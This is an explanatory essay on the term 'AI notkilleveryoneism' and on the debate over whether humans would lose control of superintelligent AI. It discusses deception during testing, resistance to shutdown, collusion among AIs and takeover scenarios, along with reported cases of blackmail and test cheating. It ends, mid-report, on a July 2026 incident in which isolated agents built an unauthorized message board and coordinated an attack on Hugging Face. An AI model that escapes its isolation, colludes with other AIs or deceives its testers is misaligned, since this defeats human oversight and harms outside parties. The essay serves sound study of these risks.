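# Notkilleveryoneism, or keeping advanced AI from killing everyone

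## What the word means and which outcomes it rules out

AI notkilleveryoneism is a name for the goal of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from killing all, or nearly all, human beings, and for the research and political work towards that goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is credited with coining the word. He has argued for some twenty years that machines much smarter than people would, by default, kill them. People who feared human extinction had earlier called their field "AI safety" or "AI alignment", but both names came to cover many other concerns. Yudkowsky chose a joking name because he wanted one too blunt for anyone to stretch in that way.

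The goal of notkilleveryoneism needs a definition because people who use the word disagree about how many survivors would count as success. The wording also doesn't rule out several outcomes that almost anyone would call a disaster.

### Where the name came from

According to Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most of the people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity originally called themselves AI safety advocates, until groups with smaller worries took over the name. He thinks those groups wanted to borrow some of the authority the extinction camp had from its more sophisticated arguments and the endorsements of famous scientists. The camp switched to "AI alignment" rather than fight over the old name in public, and outsiders adopted that too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name that nobody could co-opt.

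Landau-Taylor is a critic of the movement (his essay argues that its political strategy has backfired for two decades), and the motive he attributes to its rivals is his own interpretation. The movement was also partly responsible for broadening the term. Around 2015, researchers worried about extinction began to present "AI safety" as a field that included more ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, because this made the subject respectable among academics. The term later came to cover work on biased algorithms too. People who do that work have a fair complaint that if "safety" means only safety from extinction, then the harm a biased system does to someone is apparently not a safety problem.

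The claim that the word was stolen is even weaker for "alignment". The dated history in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum thread, begins in 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who meant something much broader than survival. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, makes this point at length in a comment in the thread *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*. By "value alignment" Russell meant matching an AI's utility function (the score it tries to maximise) to the values of the human race. A MIRI paper defined an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano adopted the word in 2017 at MIRI's suggestion and uses it for AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Yudkowsky's definition was the broadest, covering all research relevant to building advanced AIs that produce good outcomes in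 the real world when run.

Christiano thinks that last definition is terrible because it turns every argument about which research matters into an argument about what the word refers to. He blames a community that defined its terms badly and then complained when other people used them differently, and doesn't think anyone corrupted a term that had been clear.

Christiano seems to be right about the definitions. Another participant in the thread half conceded the point, but replied that talk of alignment on LessWrong, the forum where many of these debates take place, had in practice usually been about extinction, which can also be true. This participant was annoyed that AI companies had begun to use "alignment" for teaching chatbots to understand and follow instructions, which he saw as just making the product more capable. Christiano counts teaching a model to understand an instruction as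 improving its capability, but getting a model that already understands the instruction to follow it as alignment. He called the issue "a lame thing to get angry at labs about".

The date of the new name is uncertain. legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a copy of the entry in the user-edited dictionary Wiktionary, credits the name to Yudkowsky and dates it to 2023, but gives no supporting quotation. Other evidence fits that year or the months just before it. On 7 October 2022, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that the meaning of "alignment" was drifting too and that he might need a new word soon. His post *Deep Deceptiveness*, dated 21 March 2023 in MIRI's archive, opens by announcing a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The older term in brackets suggests that he did not yet expect his readers to know the newer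 one. Christiano's comment, which refers to the name as a recent and amusing proposal, probably comes from around the same time, since he says there that he has used "alignment" consistently for six years.

A blogger titled a short post *AI Notkilleveryoneism* in May 2023, and the word still appears in newsletters and forum threads, often half-jokingly. But Landau-Taylor reports that it failed to catch on among the people it was meant for, and says the movement now has no agreed name for itself. Critics call its members "AI doomers". Many of them find the term somewhat offensive, and some have adopted it for lack of a better one.

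A commenter in *Scary demos isn't exciting as Deep Science but its influence on policy* wished for one standard name for all work on reducing existential risk from AI. It would cover governance, lobbying and model testing, so that "alignment" could go back to meaning something narrow. "Notkilleveryoneism" is a poor fit for that role. It seems too informal for government use, and Christiano, who likes the word, would apply it only to the problem of an AI that deliberately kills everyone.

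### A deliberately low bar

Yudkowsky spelled out the standard behind the name before the name was in use. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everybody. Landau-Taylor notes that people use "AGI" for everything from a nearly omniscient computer to a chatbot that usually gets its facts right. Yudkowsky means something near the top of that range, and he explains what he would accept from such a system before he starts the list.

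He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a very large and useful engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A few lines later he sets an even lower standard, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment."

He asks only for justifiable cause to believe that a particular AI will not kill literally everyone, and he does not care which method provides it. He does not require a mathematical proof that the AI is safe, or certainty that it will spare everyone. Nor does he require that its values match human values exactly, or that it can settle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people differ.

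This threshold is low. An AI with a 49 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive and a 51 percent chance of killing no one would meet it, though its expected death toll would be close to four billion. Yudkowsky is making a claim about difficulty, not proposing an acceptable level of risk. He thinks nearly all of the work is in getting from "certain to kill everybody" to anything noticeably less than certain, and that whoever manages that could push the chance below five percent with slightly more effort. Soares adopts the same threshold and expects that a group that could meet it with a truly powerful AI would probably have solved most of the alignment problem already, and could then reduce the risk much further.

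The two versions of the bar do not quite match. Suppose an AI is sure to kill all but 80 million people. By the second version, somebody has solved alignment, because there are survivors. By the first, the AI fails, because it is certain to kill more than a billion people. This difference hardly matters if Yudkowsky is right that the outcome will be either total death or something near safety, with little in between, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks an AI might seize power and kill billions without killing everybody.

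Two conditions keep the bar from being trivial. The AI has to be useful for something big. Soares points out that people can already build AI systems that will not destroy the world, and that the hard part is a system both safe and relevant, by which he means able to end the period in which somebody else might build a fatal one. (Under So8res's post a reader objected to pinning so much on one system, and described safety as a continuing process with many layers, from monitoring to the way a company deploys its models.)

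The other condition is that people have to meet this standard on the *first critical try*, meaning the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone. A fatal error at that point would leave nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky says he does not think alignment is impossible. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he writes, people would work out which ideas work, and with a textbook from a century in the future they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He is pessimistic about doing it in the time available, with present techniques and without a second attempt.

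### Four concepts the arguments rely on

Yudkowsky assumes readers already know the terms "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence", and tells those who don't to find another introduction. Both ideas appear in nearly every argument about AI and extinction, usually alongside two other terms.

A *superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and research. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster.

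An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the word for goals that conflict with human interests. The two definitions usually cover the same systems, but the second would also cover an AI whose makers meant it to do harm.

*Orthogonality* is the thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any aim. The worry, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne put it in *AI Safety*, is that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity.

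*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, especially gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI that designs batteries and an AI that proves theorems would both make more progress with more computers, and neither could continue if someone switched it off.

The orthogonality thesis is easy to overstate. As defined here, it means only that great intelligence does not by itself guarantee decent aims. It leaves open which aims an AI will actually have. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Response to nostalgebraist*, calls this the weak form of the thesis. He distinguishes it from a strong form, in which all possible values are equally likely to turn up in a system that people select purely for intelligence, and complains that nobody has ever stated the strong form precisely. Making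 it precise would require specifying the range of values and a way to measure how likely each one is.

Byrnes, a researcher who studies the risks of AI designs that resemble the human brain, agrees with the complaint. He rejects the strong form and thinks only the weak form deserves the name. He replaces the strong form with a conditional claim that if nothing in particular about an AI's code or training leads to kindness for its own sake, people should expect such kindness not to appear. He calls this a very big "if", because something in the training may well lead to it, and the argument then has to be about how actual systems work. His claim is much more modest than the caricature in which an AI's mind is picked at random from all possible minds.

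### Extinction, existential catastrophe and the cases in between

*Extinction* means that no human beings are left alive. *Existential catastrophe* is a broader term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines to include both the end of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under either definition, an existential catastrophe can leave billions of people alive, for example under a permanent tyranny.

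Specialists use the term "existential risk" differently. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) contrasts Bostrom with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who prefers to keep "existential risk" for extinction and "existential safety" for preserving existence. The wider sense of "existential risk" also includes outcomes other than extinction, most often *disempowerment*, in which humans are alive but have permanently lost control of their future.

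Four imaginary outcomes show how these goals come apart from notkilleveryoneism. In each one an advanced AI is the cause.

| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Does it fail notkilleveryoneism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of people die; about 80 million survive and rebuild | No | No, if the recovery is full | Yes if "nearly everyone" counts; no if only "everyone" does |
| Everyone lives, but humans are permanently disempowered | No | Yes, on the usual reading | No |
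| The AI kills most people and keeps a small group alive | No | Yes, if the group never regains its freedom | Yes if "nearly everyone" counts; no if only "everyone" does |
| Births cease and the AI kills nobody | Yes, within about a century | Yes | Not by the letter |

The first outcome would be by far the worst event in human history, with some eight billion dead, but it is not extinction or, given a full recovery, an existential catastrophe. It counts as a success if the name is read literally, and also under "any survivors" in Yudkowsky's list. Under his other threshold, a billion deaths, it is a failure, as most people would expect. Very few people who say they want AI not to kill everyone would be content if only one percent survived, which is a strong reason to read "everyone" as all *or nearly all* people.

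Disempowerment is the reverse case. Nobody dies, so the goal as worded is met, but a person who cares about humanity's freedom may still think that nearly everything has been lost. The table includes the qualifier "On the usual reading" because the definitions depend on humanity's potential, and one could imagine people flourishing as never before under a permanent guardian. Humanity would then thrive but never again decide its own course. Whether it would have lost its potential depends on what that potential was for, which Bostrom's and Ord's wording does not settle.

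The third outcome, a few thousand people in something like a reserve, shows why "any survivors" works only as a rhetorical minimum. It satisfies the words and defeats any purpose that somebody could have had in using them. (Whether an AI in control would bother to keep such a group is a separate dispute.)

The fourth outcome is hard to classify because of the word "kill". An AI that made everyone infertile would cause extinction without shortening anyone's life, so it would neither cross the billion-death threshold nor literally kill everyone. Most people who use the word "notkilleveryoneism" would surely still count this as a failure, since the last people would die in a world that an AI had emptied. The judgement is harder if people freely stop having children because they have come to prefer artificial companions. Humanity would still go extinct, but it would be odd to say that the AI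 had killed everyone.

The goal does not cover smaller harms. A participant in the forum thread *Don't Call It AI Alignment* imagines an AGI that is perfectly guaranteed never to conquer humanity but kills thousands of people every year. This AGI would satisfy every version of notkilleveryoneism. The participant uses the example to criticize the term "AI safety", since hardly anyone would call such a machine safe. Yudkowsky's term is less misleading here because its wording makes clear that smaller harms are excluded.

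The name is vaguer about how the deaths happen. Christiano's gloss, an AI that *deliberately* kills everyone, would exclude an AI that killed everyone as a side effect of something else, and probably also a human group that used an obedient AI to make a plague. Cappelen and colleagues include all of these cases, whether the deaths are intentional or accidental and whether they result from misalignment or misuse. The phrase "does not kill everyone" gives no reason to prefer the narrower reading, since the deaths are just as bad for the victims either way. Still, most of the writing under this name is about misaligned systems, and making an AI obey its operators does not stop operators who want to kill people.

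### Whether the goal needs the far future

Many of the people most worried about AI are *longtermists*, who believe that the effects of present choices on the very distant future matter enormously because so many people could live in it. This has led critics to suspect that "notkilleveryoneism" is disguised longtermism.

nostalgebraist puts the suspicion with some wit. Who on earth, he asks, would want to be a not-notkilleveryoneist? But the people behind the name do not, in his view, mean by these ordinary words what an ordinary person would mean. Everyone alive is going to die anyway, "in a hundred years, if not fifty", AI or no AI. If the end of all these lives is already on the calendar, the thing that really troubles the worriers must be what comes afterwards, and who or what inherits the world.

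Byrnes answers that he has two separate reasons for not wanting AI to kill all humans. The first is that he probably would not want the long-term future that followed. The second is that he does not want to be murdered, and that people have children with plans of their own. The name refers to the second reason. Byrnes sees nothing underhand in that, since a problem can be worth solving for several reasons and it is natural to lead with the most intuitive one. He adds that the average person has every right not to be murdered and probably has no worked-out opinion about the distant future.

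Byrnes is plainly right on the narrow point. The fact that everyone dies eventually doesn't excuse murder. If an AI kills a woman of thirty who would have lived to eighty-five, she loses fifty-five years, and people can object to that without any view about the distant future. The same objection applies to killing all eight billion people, so the goal of preventing it rests on premises that practically everyone already holds.

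Part of nostalgebraist's suspicion still holds, though, because people rank the outcomes in the table differently. For somebody who counts only people now alive, going from 99 percent dead to 100 percent dead adds about 80 million deaths to some eight billion, which is one percent worse. For a longtermist, that last step contains most of the loss, because every later generation would have descended from those 80 million. An end to births would take no years of life from anyone now living, though it might make those years much worse, but a longtermist would consider it about as bad as everyone being killed. People who both call their work notkilleveryoneism can therefore disagree about which disaster to spend money on preventing. Byrnes's own example involves both concerns, since one of the hopes he gives those children is to have kids themselves.

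The rest of the exchange concerns a world in which AI has already wiped out humanity and spread through the galaxy. Both men allow that such a future could be good or bad. nostalgebraist says he cannot imagine a population of superhuman geniuses, each with some inane goal, failing to notice that ruthlessly undercutting one another leaves them all worse off. Byrnes replies that cooperation does not require kindness. Companies cooperate without caring about each other's profits, relying instead on contracts, collateral, audited accounts and reputation. He argues that AIs could do the same and build an orderly, successful civilisation in which no one feels friendship or compassion for its own sake. Byrnes says a future containing only such minds would be bad, though he grants that he cannot prove this moral claim.

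nostalgebraist finds this position bleak. He compares the person who holds it to a soldier who admits that he would have worn the other uniform had he been born across the border, and who then goes into battle and kills for his own flag as though it were all-important. Byrnes accepts most of the comparison. He is a moral antirealist, meaning that he thinks no moral facts exist apart from what people value, and he is content to fight for friendship and against suffering because those are in fact the things he values.

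People can support notkilleveryoneism without settling any of that. Someone might be convinced that the machines that replaced us would lead wonderful lives and still object to their killing eight billion people. In this one respect, the goal is stricter than avoiding existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it. His definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, which arguably includes machines designed by humans. A galaxy full of flourishing AIs might therefore not count as an existential catastrophe, even if every human had been killed to make room for it.

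### The trouble with "literally everyone"

A reader who shares most of the worry raises a more damaging objection in the comments under Byrnes's post. He argues that the case for an AI takeover killing literally every human is weak. He puts the chance of that, given a takeover by misaligned AI, at under fifty percent, though he thinks there is a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. He reasons that the AI might be very slightly kind, or might keep people alive for reasons of trade.

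If the reader is right, the name describes an outcome that many people who use it do not, on reflection, expect. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have been somewhat disingenuous, because they talk of everyone dying but concede when pressed that an AI might well spare or preserve some people. He thinks people say "kill literally everyone" because it is convenient, and lose some accuracy by doing so. He compares this to a man who says he works on stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everybody in the United States. If asked whether he really expected that to happen, the man would have to say no, and explain that he was actually worried about what Putin might do with more power, so his description of his job would be misleading even if the job was well worth doing.

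Byrnes's reply separates three things a person might say: that they work on the problem of notkilleveryoneism, that an AI takeover or other existential catastrophe is more than 90% likely (a figure Byrnes thinks is too high), and that the problem deserves attention because AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Byrnes supposed that the reader objected to the third, which runs the first two together. The reader described his complaint differently. He doesn't mind people giving very high odds that AI will kill literally everyone, as long as they have seriously considered the counterarguments first. He mainly objects to the name, which he thinks misleads by default when the speaker doesn't regard the death of literally everyone as a central outcome of a takeover. Byrnes mentioned that he doesn't use the word himself, and he changed a sentence in his post to refer to the *possibility* of AI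 killing all humans.

Reading the goal as "all or nearly all" solves part of this problem. Someone who expects a takeover to leave a few million survivors can then use the word without exaggerating, and the billion-death threshold in *AGI Ruin* shows that Yudkowsky always cared about catastrophes that would kill fewer than everyone. This reading does not help if most people would probably survive a takeover. The reader observes that this distinction matters little to Yudkowsky and Soares because, as longtermists, they would count the loss of the long-term future as a disaster even if the AI left some people alive. Other people's views may depend on it entirely. For someone who thinks that AIs will probably end up in charge and that humans will probably survive under them in good conditions, the word describes a fear they do not have and leaves out the outcome they expect.

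## The argument that humans would lose control of a superintelligence

The case for expecting an AI takeover rests mainly on *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that he and Soares published in September 2025. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it. David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* thought that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, called the two men earnest but wrong and said they had failed to make a scientific case from evidence. Clara Collier, in the effective altruist magazine *Asterisk*, found the book less coherent than their earlier work.

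Neither work sets out its premises in order. Yudkowsky called his own list a poorly organized set of rants, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers parables in place of premises. (The three founded an AI company, Mechanize, and wrote in reply to critics who say that their work will destroy the world, so they are not neutral either.) The argument can be reconstructed in five steps:

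1. AI can become far more capable than people, including at strategy and research.
2. Training shapes how an AI behaves without fixing what it aims at.
3. Developers can train and test an AI only in conditions where its failures are survivable, and good behaviour there may not carry over to conditions where they are not.
4. A capable AI with the wrong aims would seek power and resist correction, and it could win.
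5. The first time anyone runs such a system, a fatal error leaves nobody to correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's, people will almost certainly lose control of it. They argue separately that it would then kill everyone.

The argument depends most on the premises about training and about safe conditions. If developers could choose an AI's aims, its power would be no threat in itself, and if bad aims always showed up in testing, developers could fix them in time. The word "certainly" depends on the premise about the first critical try. Without it, the other premises describe a hard engineering problem of a kind that people often solve after several failures. Even somebody who gives each premise a 90 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument only a 59 percent chance.

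### AI can become far more capable than people

Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. He says that within a day or so it surpassed everything people had learned about Go, so the lack of human teachers did not keep it near human level.

Yudkowsky also gives a more theoretical argument that a better reasoner could learn much more than people do from the same observations. One bit of unpredictable information, such as the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the possible explanations, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty such bits are enough to pick one explanation out of about a million, but people usually need far more evidence than that to reach an idea. There are limits, but he thinks they are very far above us and that nothing guarantees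 progress towards them will be slow enough for people to react.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, objects to using Go as a guide to AI progress. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer can play millions of games and score every one without help, but scientific research has no such automatic way to score results. DeepMind could probably also train a program to sort lists better than any human in about a second, and nobody would take that as a sign of sudden superintelligence. Pope expects competence across many tasks to rise much more smoothly than skill at any single task.

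That is a good objection to Yudkowsky's example, but it concerns the speed of progress, not its limit. Pope expects AI to progress more smoothly, "though not necessarily more slowly". He also thinks an AI could be dangerous while still worse than people at some tasks. If he is right, AI could become dangerous before it meets the full definition of a superintelligence. Whether progress is smooth matters more for the premise about the first critical try.

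### Training shapes behaviour without fixing aims

Developers train a neural network by *gradient descent*. They give it an input, score how far its output is from what they wanted, and adjust its internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The score depends on what the network does, and different aims could lead it to do the same thing.

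An AI that wants to help its users and one that wants high ratings from them get the same rewards in training as long as being helpful is the only way to get high ratings. They behave differently once they can deceive the raters or take over the machine that records the ratings. Yudkowsky adds that human raters make systematic mistakes, so even an AI that learned their judgements perfectly would learn those mistakes.

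His main evidence comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured only what helped people leave copies of their genes. Yet the people it produced care about sex, food, friends and children, and they use contraception. Hardly any of them care how many copies of their genes they leave. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in the book with ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the rule that evolution rewards survival and reproduction.

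Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but that an unintended aim goes uncorrected if it happens to match the intended one in every training case, since it causes no failures. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good aims do. In the book, he and Soares go further and call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it.

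Pope thinks we can learn roughly nothing from the comparison with evolution about how hard alignment is. Evolution acts on the genome, which sets up how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The connections between brain cells store what a person learns, and evolution doesn't set them. In an AI, the genome corresponds to the training code, and the connections correspond to the network's internal numbers, which gradient descent adjusts directly.

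On this view, each modern human is a new learner who grows up in the city, not a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then moved there. Two learners raised in different places usually behave more differently from each other than one learner does when it visits both, so treating human history as a training run makes AI look less predictable than it is. Pope also points out that evolution had no way to make our ancestors value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI that has read a large part of the internet has a concept of human values.

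In his account, people come to want ice cream simply because eating it fires built-in reward circuits. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI for bad actions. He admits this is not easy, since they often use a reward system that was itself learned and whose exact workings they don't know.

Barnett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how much information evolution can control. A genome holds very little information compared with a brain, and none of what a person learns in life. They think raising a child is a closer parallel to training an AI. If everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably grow up to agree.

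Christiano, who set out his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky in June 2022, prefers to compare training to animal breeding, because breeders choose what they select for. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite plausibly have both traits, at least up to the current range of human abilities.

Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this in the list, predicting that readers would point to differences between evolution and gradient descent. He replied that evolution is the only known case of an optimizing process producing a general intelligence. He advised readers to be sceptical of anyone who ignores this one warning, especially if they do not name equally lethal things that will go wrong instead.

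But a single case with a known structural difference is weak evidence, and a critic can point that out without offering a rival list of dangers. Pope's distinction between shaping a learner and shaping what it learns is real and removes much of the support for "vanishingly unlikely", but it doesn't show that training will produce the intended aims. A child raised to disapprove of moneylending usually will, but some people break the rules they grew up with, and "usually" isn't reliable enough for a system that might be stronger than everyone else together. The more modest claim that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good aims still stands, and Pope's own remark about learned reward systems supports it.

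Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from actual AI systems in an online appendix to their book. They list six kinds of case, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, a chatbot that praised Hitler, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. They say one would expect such behavior if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter.

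Barnett and colleagues are right about the word "alien", but an AI doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous. A blackmailer with human motives and superhuman abilities would still be a bad thing to have in charge. Barnett and colleagues have a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares in particular, who seem to favour making humans more intelligent. If superintelligent people would be acceptable, then AIs morally similar to people should be too. This is a fair point against Yudkowsky and Soares, but it won't reassure a reader who fears both superintelligent people and superintelligent AIs.

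### Good behaviour in safe conditions may not carry over

Developers can't teach an AI not to seize the world by letting it try and penalizing the attempt, so they have to train and test it while it is *passively safe*, meaning too weak to do great damage whatever its aims. They then have to hope that what it learned will hold when it is stronger. Yudkowsky thinks a huge part of the danger comes from this change in conditions.

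Engineers often test a system under milder conditions than it will face in use. Unlike other systems, an AI with bad aims might understand that it is being tested. While it is weak, rebellion would fail and developers would retrain it, so good behaviour serves its aims best. A trustworthy AI and a patient, untrustworthy one would then pass the same tests. Only an AI strong enough to overpower its makers has a real choice about whether to do so, and no earlier test can fully reproduce that choice.

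To roughly gauge how much this could hide, Yudkowsky imagines listing all the alignment problems of a superintelligence in the order they would naturally appear as AI gets stronger. If deliberate deception falls somewhere in the middle of the list, around half of the problems will show up only after AIs have begun to deceive their makers. Researchers can try to produce later problems in the laboratory ahead of time, but this works only if they predict which problems are coming, make them realistic, and find solutions that still hold in much stronger systems. Yudkowsky also expects that sudden jumps in ability will break several safeguards at once.

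Yudkowsky says that developers can't read an AI's aims from its internal numbers, and that a tool for doing so would be easy to spoil. If developers used the tool during training to penalize bad thoughts, the AI might learn either to have fewer of them or to have ones that the tool misses.

Pope thinks this reasoning borrows too much from computer security. A filter that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Gradient descent has no intentions, so if a training method produces an AI with decent values 99 times out of 100, nothing in the training process will steer toward the hundredth case. Pope regards such a method as very close to a solution. He grants that a badly failed attempt could create an intelligent adversary, but says this adversary could not corrupt the research that came before it. This is a strong argument for working to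 get an AI's aims right during training. It is less reassuring about testing, because a tester who gets the hundredth AI is facing an adversary.

Barnett and colleagues object most strongly to the lack of evidence. Every day, millions of people use AIs in situations that the training data never covered, often giving them new tools and powers, and people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this record because developers trained the chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk is little evidence of their underlying motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or a poisoner, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without some specific sign of murderous intent. They conclude that a theory compatible with both friendly and unfriendly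 behaviour is unfalsifiable.

The cookie example leaves out that people trust colleagues because they have met many people who shared food and hardly any who poisoned it. No one has comparable experience with AIs powerful enough to benefit from betraying humans.

Friendly behaviour in today's AIs is weak evidence that their aims are good if AIs with bad aims would be almost as likely to show it. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two theories, that present methods give AIs decent aims and that they give AIs bad aims hidden by friendly behaviour. Suppose also that the friendliness people now observe would be 95 percent likely under the first theory and 80 percent likely under the second. Observing it should then lower the person's confidence in the second theory from 50 percent to about 46. These figures are invented, but any pair this close together gives a small shift. To justify a large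 shift, a critic would have to show that bad aims should already have been visible in today's weaker systems.

Still, the charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted language models this capable and this easy to make friendly, then said their theory had been compatible with such models all along. A theory can be true without predicting the near future, but people who hold such a theory cannot count each misbehaving chatbot as evidence for it while dismissing millions of well-behaved conversations as noise.

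### A capable AI with the wrong aims would seek power and could win

The reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky makes the case about shutdown with the phrase "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of almost any other task.

He wants AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off even when this interferes with its aims. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to write a formula for such an agent. An agent that cares about finishing its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, while one that is rewarded for being switched off has a reason to provoke them into doing it. The formula would have to remove both reasons and still leave the agent useful.

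Yudkowsky compares training a general reasoner to be corrigible with teaching a machine arithmetic with one exception, that 222 plus 222 makes 555. The machine might repeat that answer on familiar questions, but its general grasp of arithmetic would push it towards the correct answer on new ones. The alternative is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to correct it. He thinks this is too complicated to get right on the first attempt.

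In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, much as a person would lose at chess to Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The person cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since that would take equal skill, but can be quite sure of losing.

The comparison explains why nobody should demand the AI's exact plan before taking the danger seriously. It does not settle how large a lead in ability the AI would need. Chess players begin with equal forces, while people would begin with the armies, the power stations and the off switch. A grandmaster can beat a beginner after giving up a queen, but not after giving up every piece except the king. (How an AI might physically overcome these disadvantages is part of the debate about whether extinction is feasible.)

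Christiano doubts that one AI would ever face a world so unprepared. He thinks that before any system could defeat humanity outright with exotic new technology, many others would be almost as capable. Those systems would either have already caused a disaster by more ordinary means or have advanced human research so far that people were much better defended. He still takes seriously the possibility that AIs will permanently disempower humanity, but he expects a messier and more gradual course of events than the sudden coup in Yudkowsky's examples.

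Yudkowsky argues in his list that rival AIs would not keep each other in check once they are superintelligent and misaligned. They might examine one another's code and make agreements that each could verify. Twenty superintelligences with twenty different aims would then cooperate with each other and leave out humans, who could not follow the reasoning. This may not answer Christiano, who is talking about an earlier period, when weaker systems could still be doing useful work for people.

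### The first critical try allows no correction

Yudkowsky says that most of the danger ultimately comes from having no second attempt. In the book, he and Soares describe a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its aims, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Researchers can test their ideas only in the "before" period, but the ideas have to work straight away in the "after" period.

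Yudkowsky also thinks time is limited, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one can. He thinks either constraint alone would be a grave challenge by historical standards, whether a single attempt with unlimited time or a deadline with unlimited attempts.

Christiano accepts that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing useful before it. He says that Yudkowsky often slides from the first claim to the second. Christiano thinks researchers can study small versions of alignment failures, try out remedies and find out which work, much as in other sciences. He is more worried about institutions. A product can work well enough to sell while the deeper problem remains, so nothing forces a company to solve that problem before it builds the next system.

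Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp "before" and "after". They ask readers to imagine people using genetic engineering to raise human intelligence over many generations. The enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but society would see many intermediate generations first and could adjust gradually. They also give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which could not conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range. In their account, developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching the problems they noticed, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

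Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the idea of slow progress with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. It would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew, because once mature they would turn on their keepers together. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody can know whether slow growth would make them safer. This is a weak objection to an analogy. The story correctly shows that slow growth does not by itself produce loyalty. But it assumes that all the dragons wait until they are grown, and one that attacked its keeper too early would warn everyone else.

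An AI also faces a first critical try, since a failed attempt to take control could lead people to shut it down and examine other AIs much more closely. Gradual progress therefore helps if some misaligned systems act too soon, people survive what they do, and the repairs still work on stronger systems. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, developers repaired faults that were visible and survivable, but this is weak evidence about an AI that hides its faults until they can no longer be repaired.

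### What AI agents did in July 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided better evidence than the critics or the defenders had when they wrote. Both began during tests of hacking ability and involved *agents*, AI systems that use a computer to work through a long task on their own.

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on such a test, each meant to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to communicate, and over the following days they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organization Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, exchanging more than 70,000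 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents divided up the work. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with more computing resources when its budget ran low. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this successor sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them to others.

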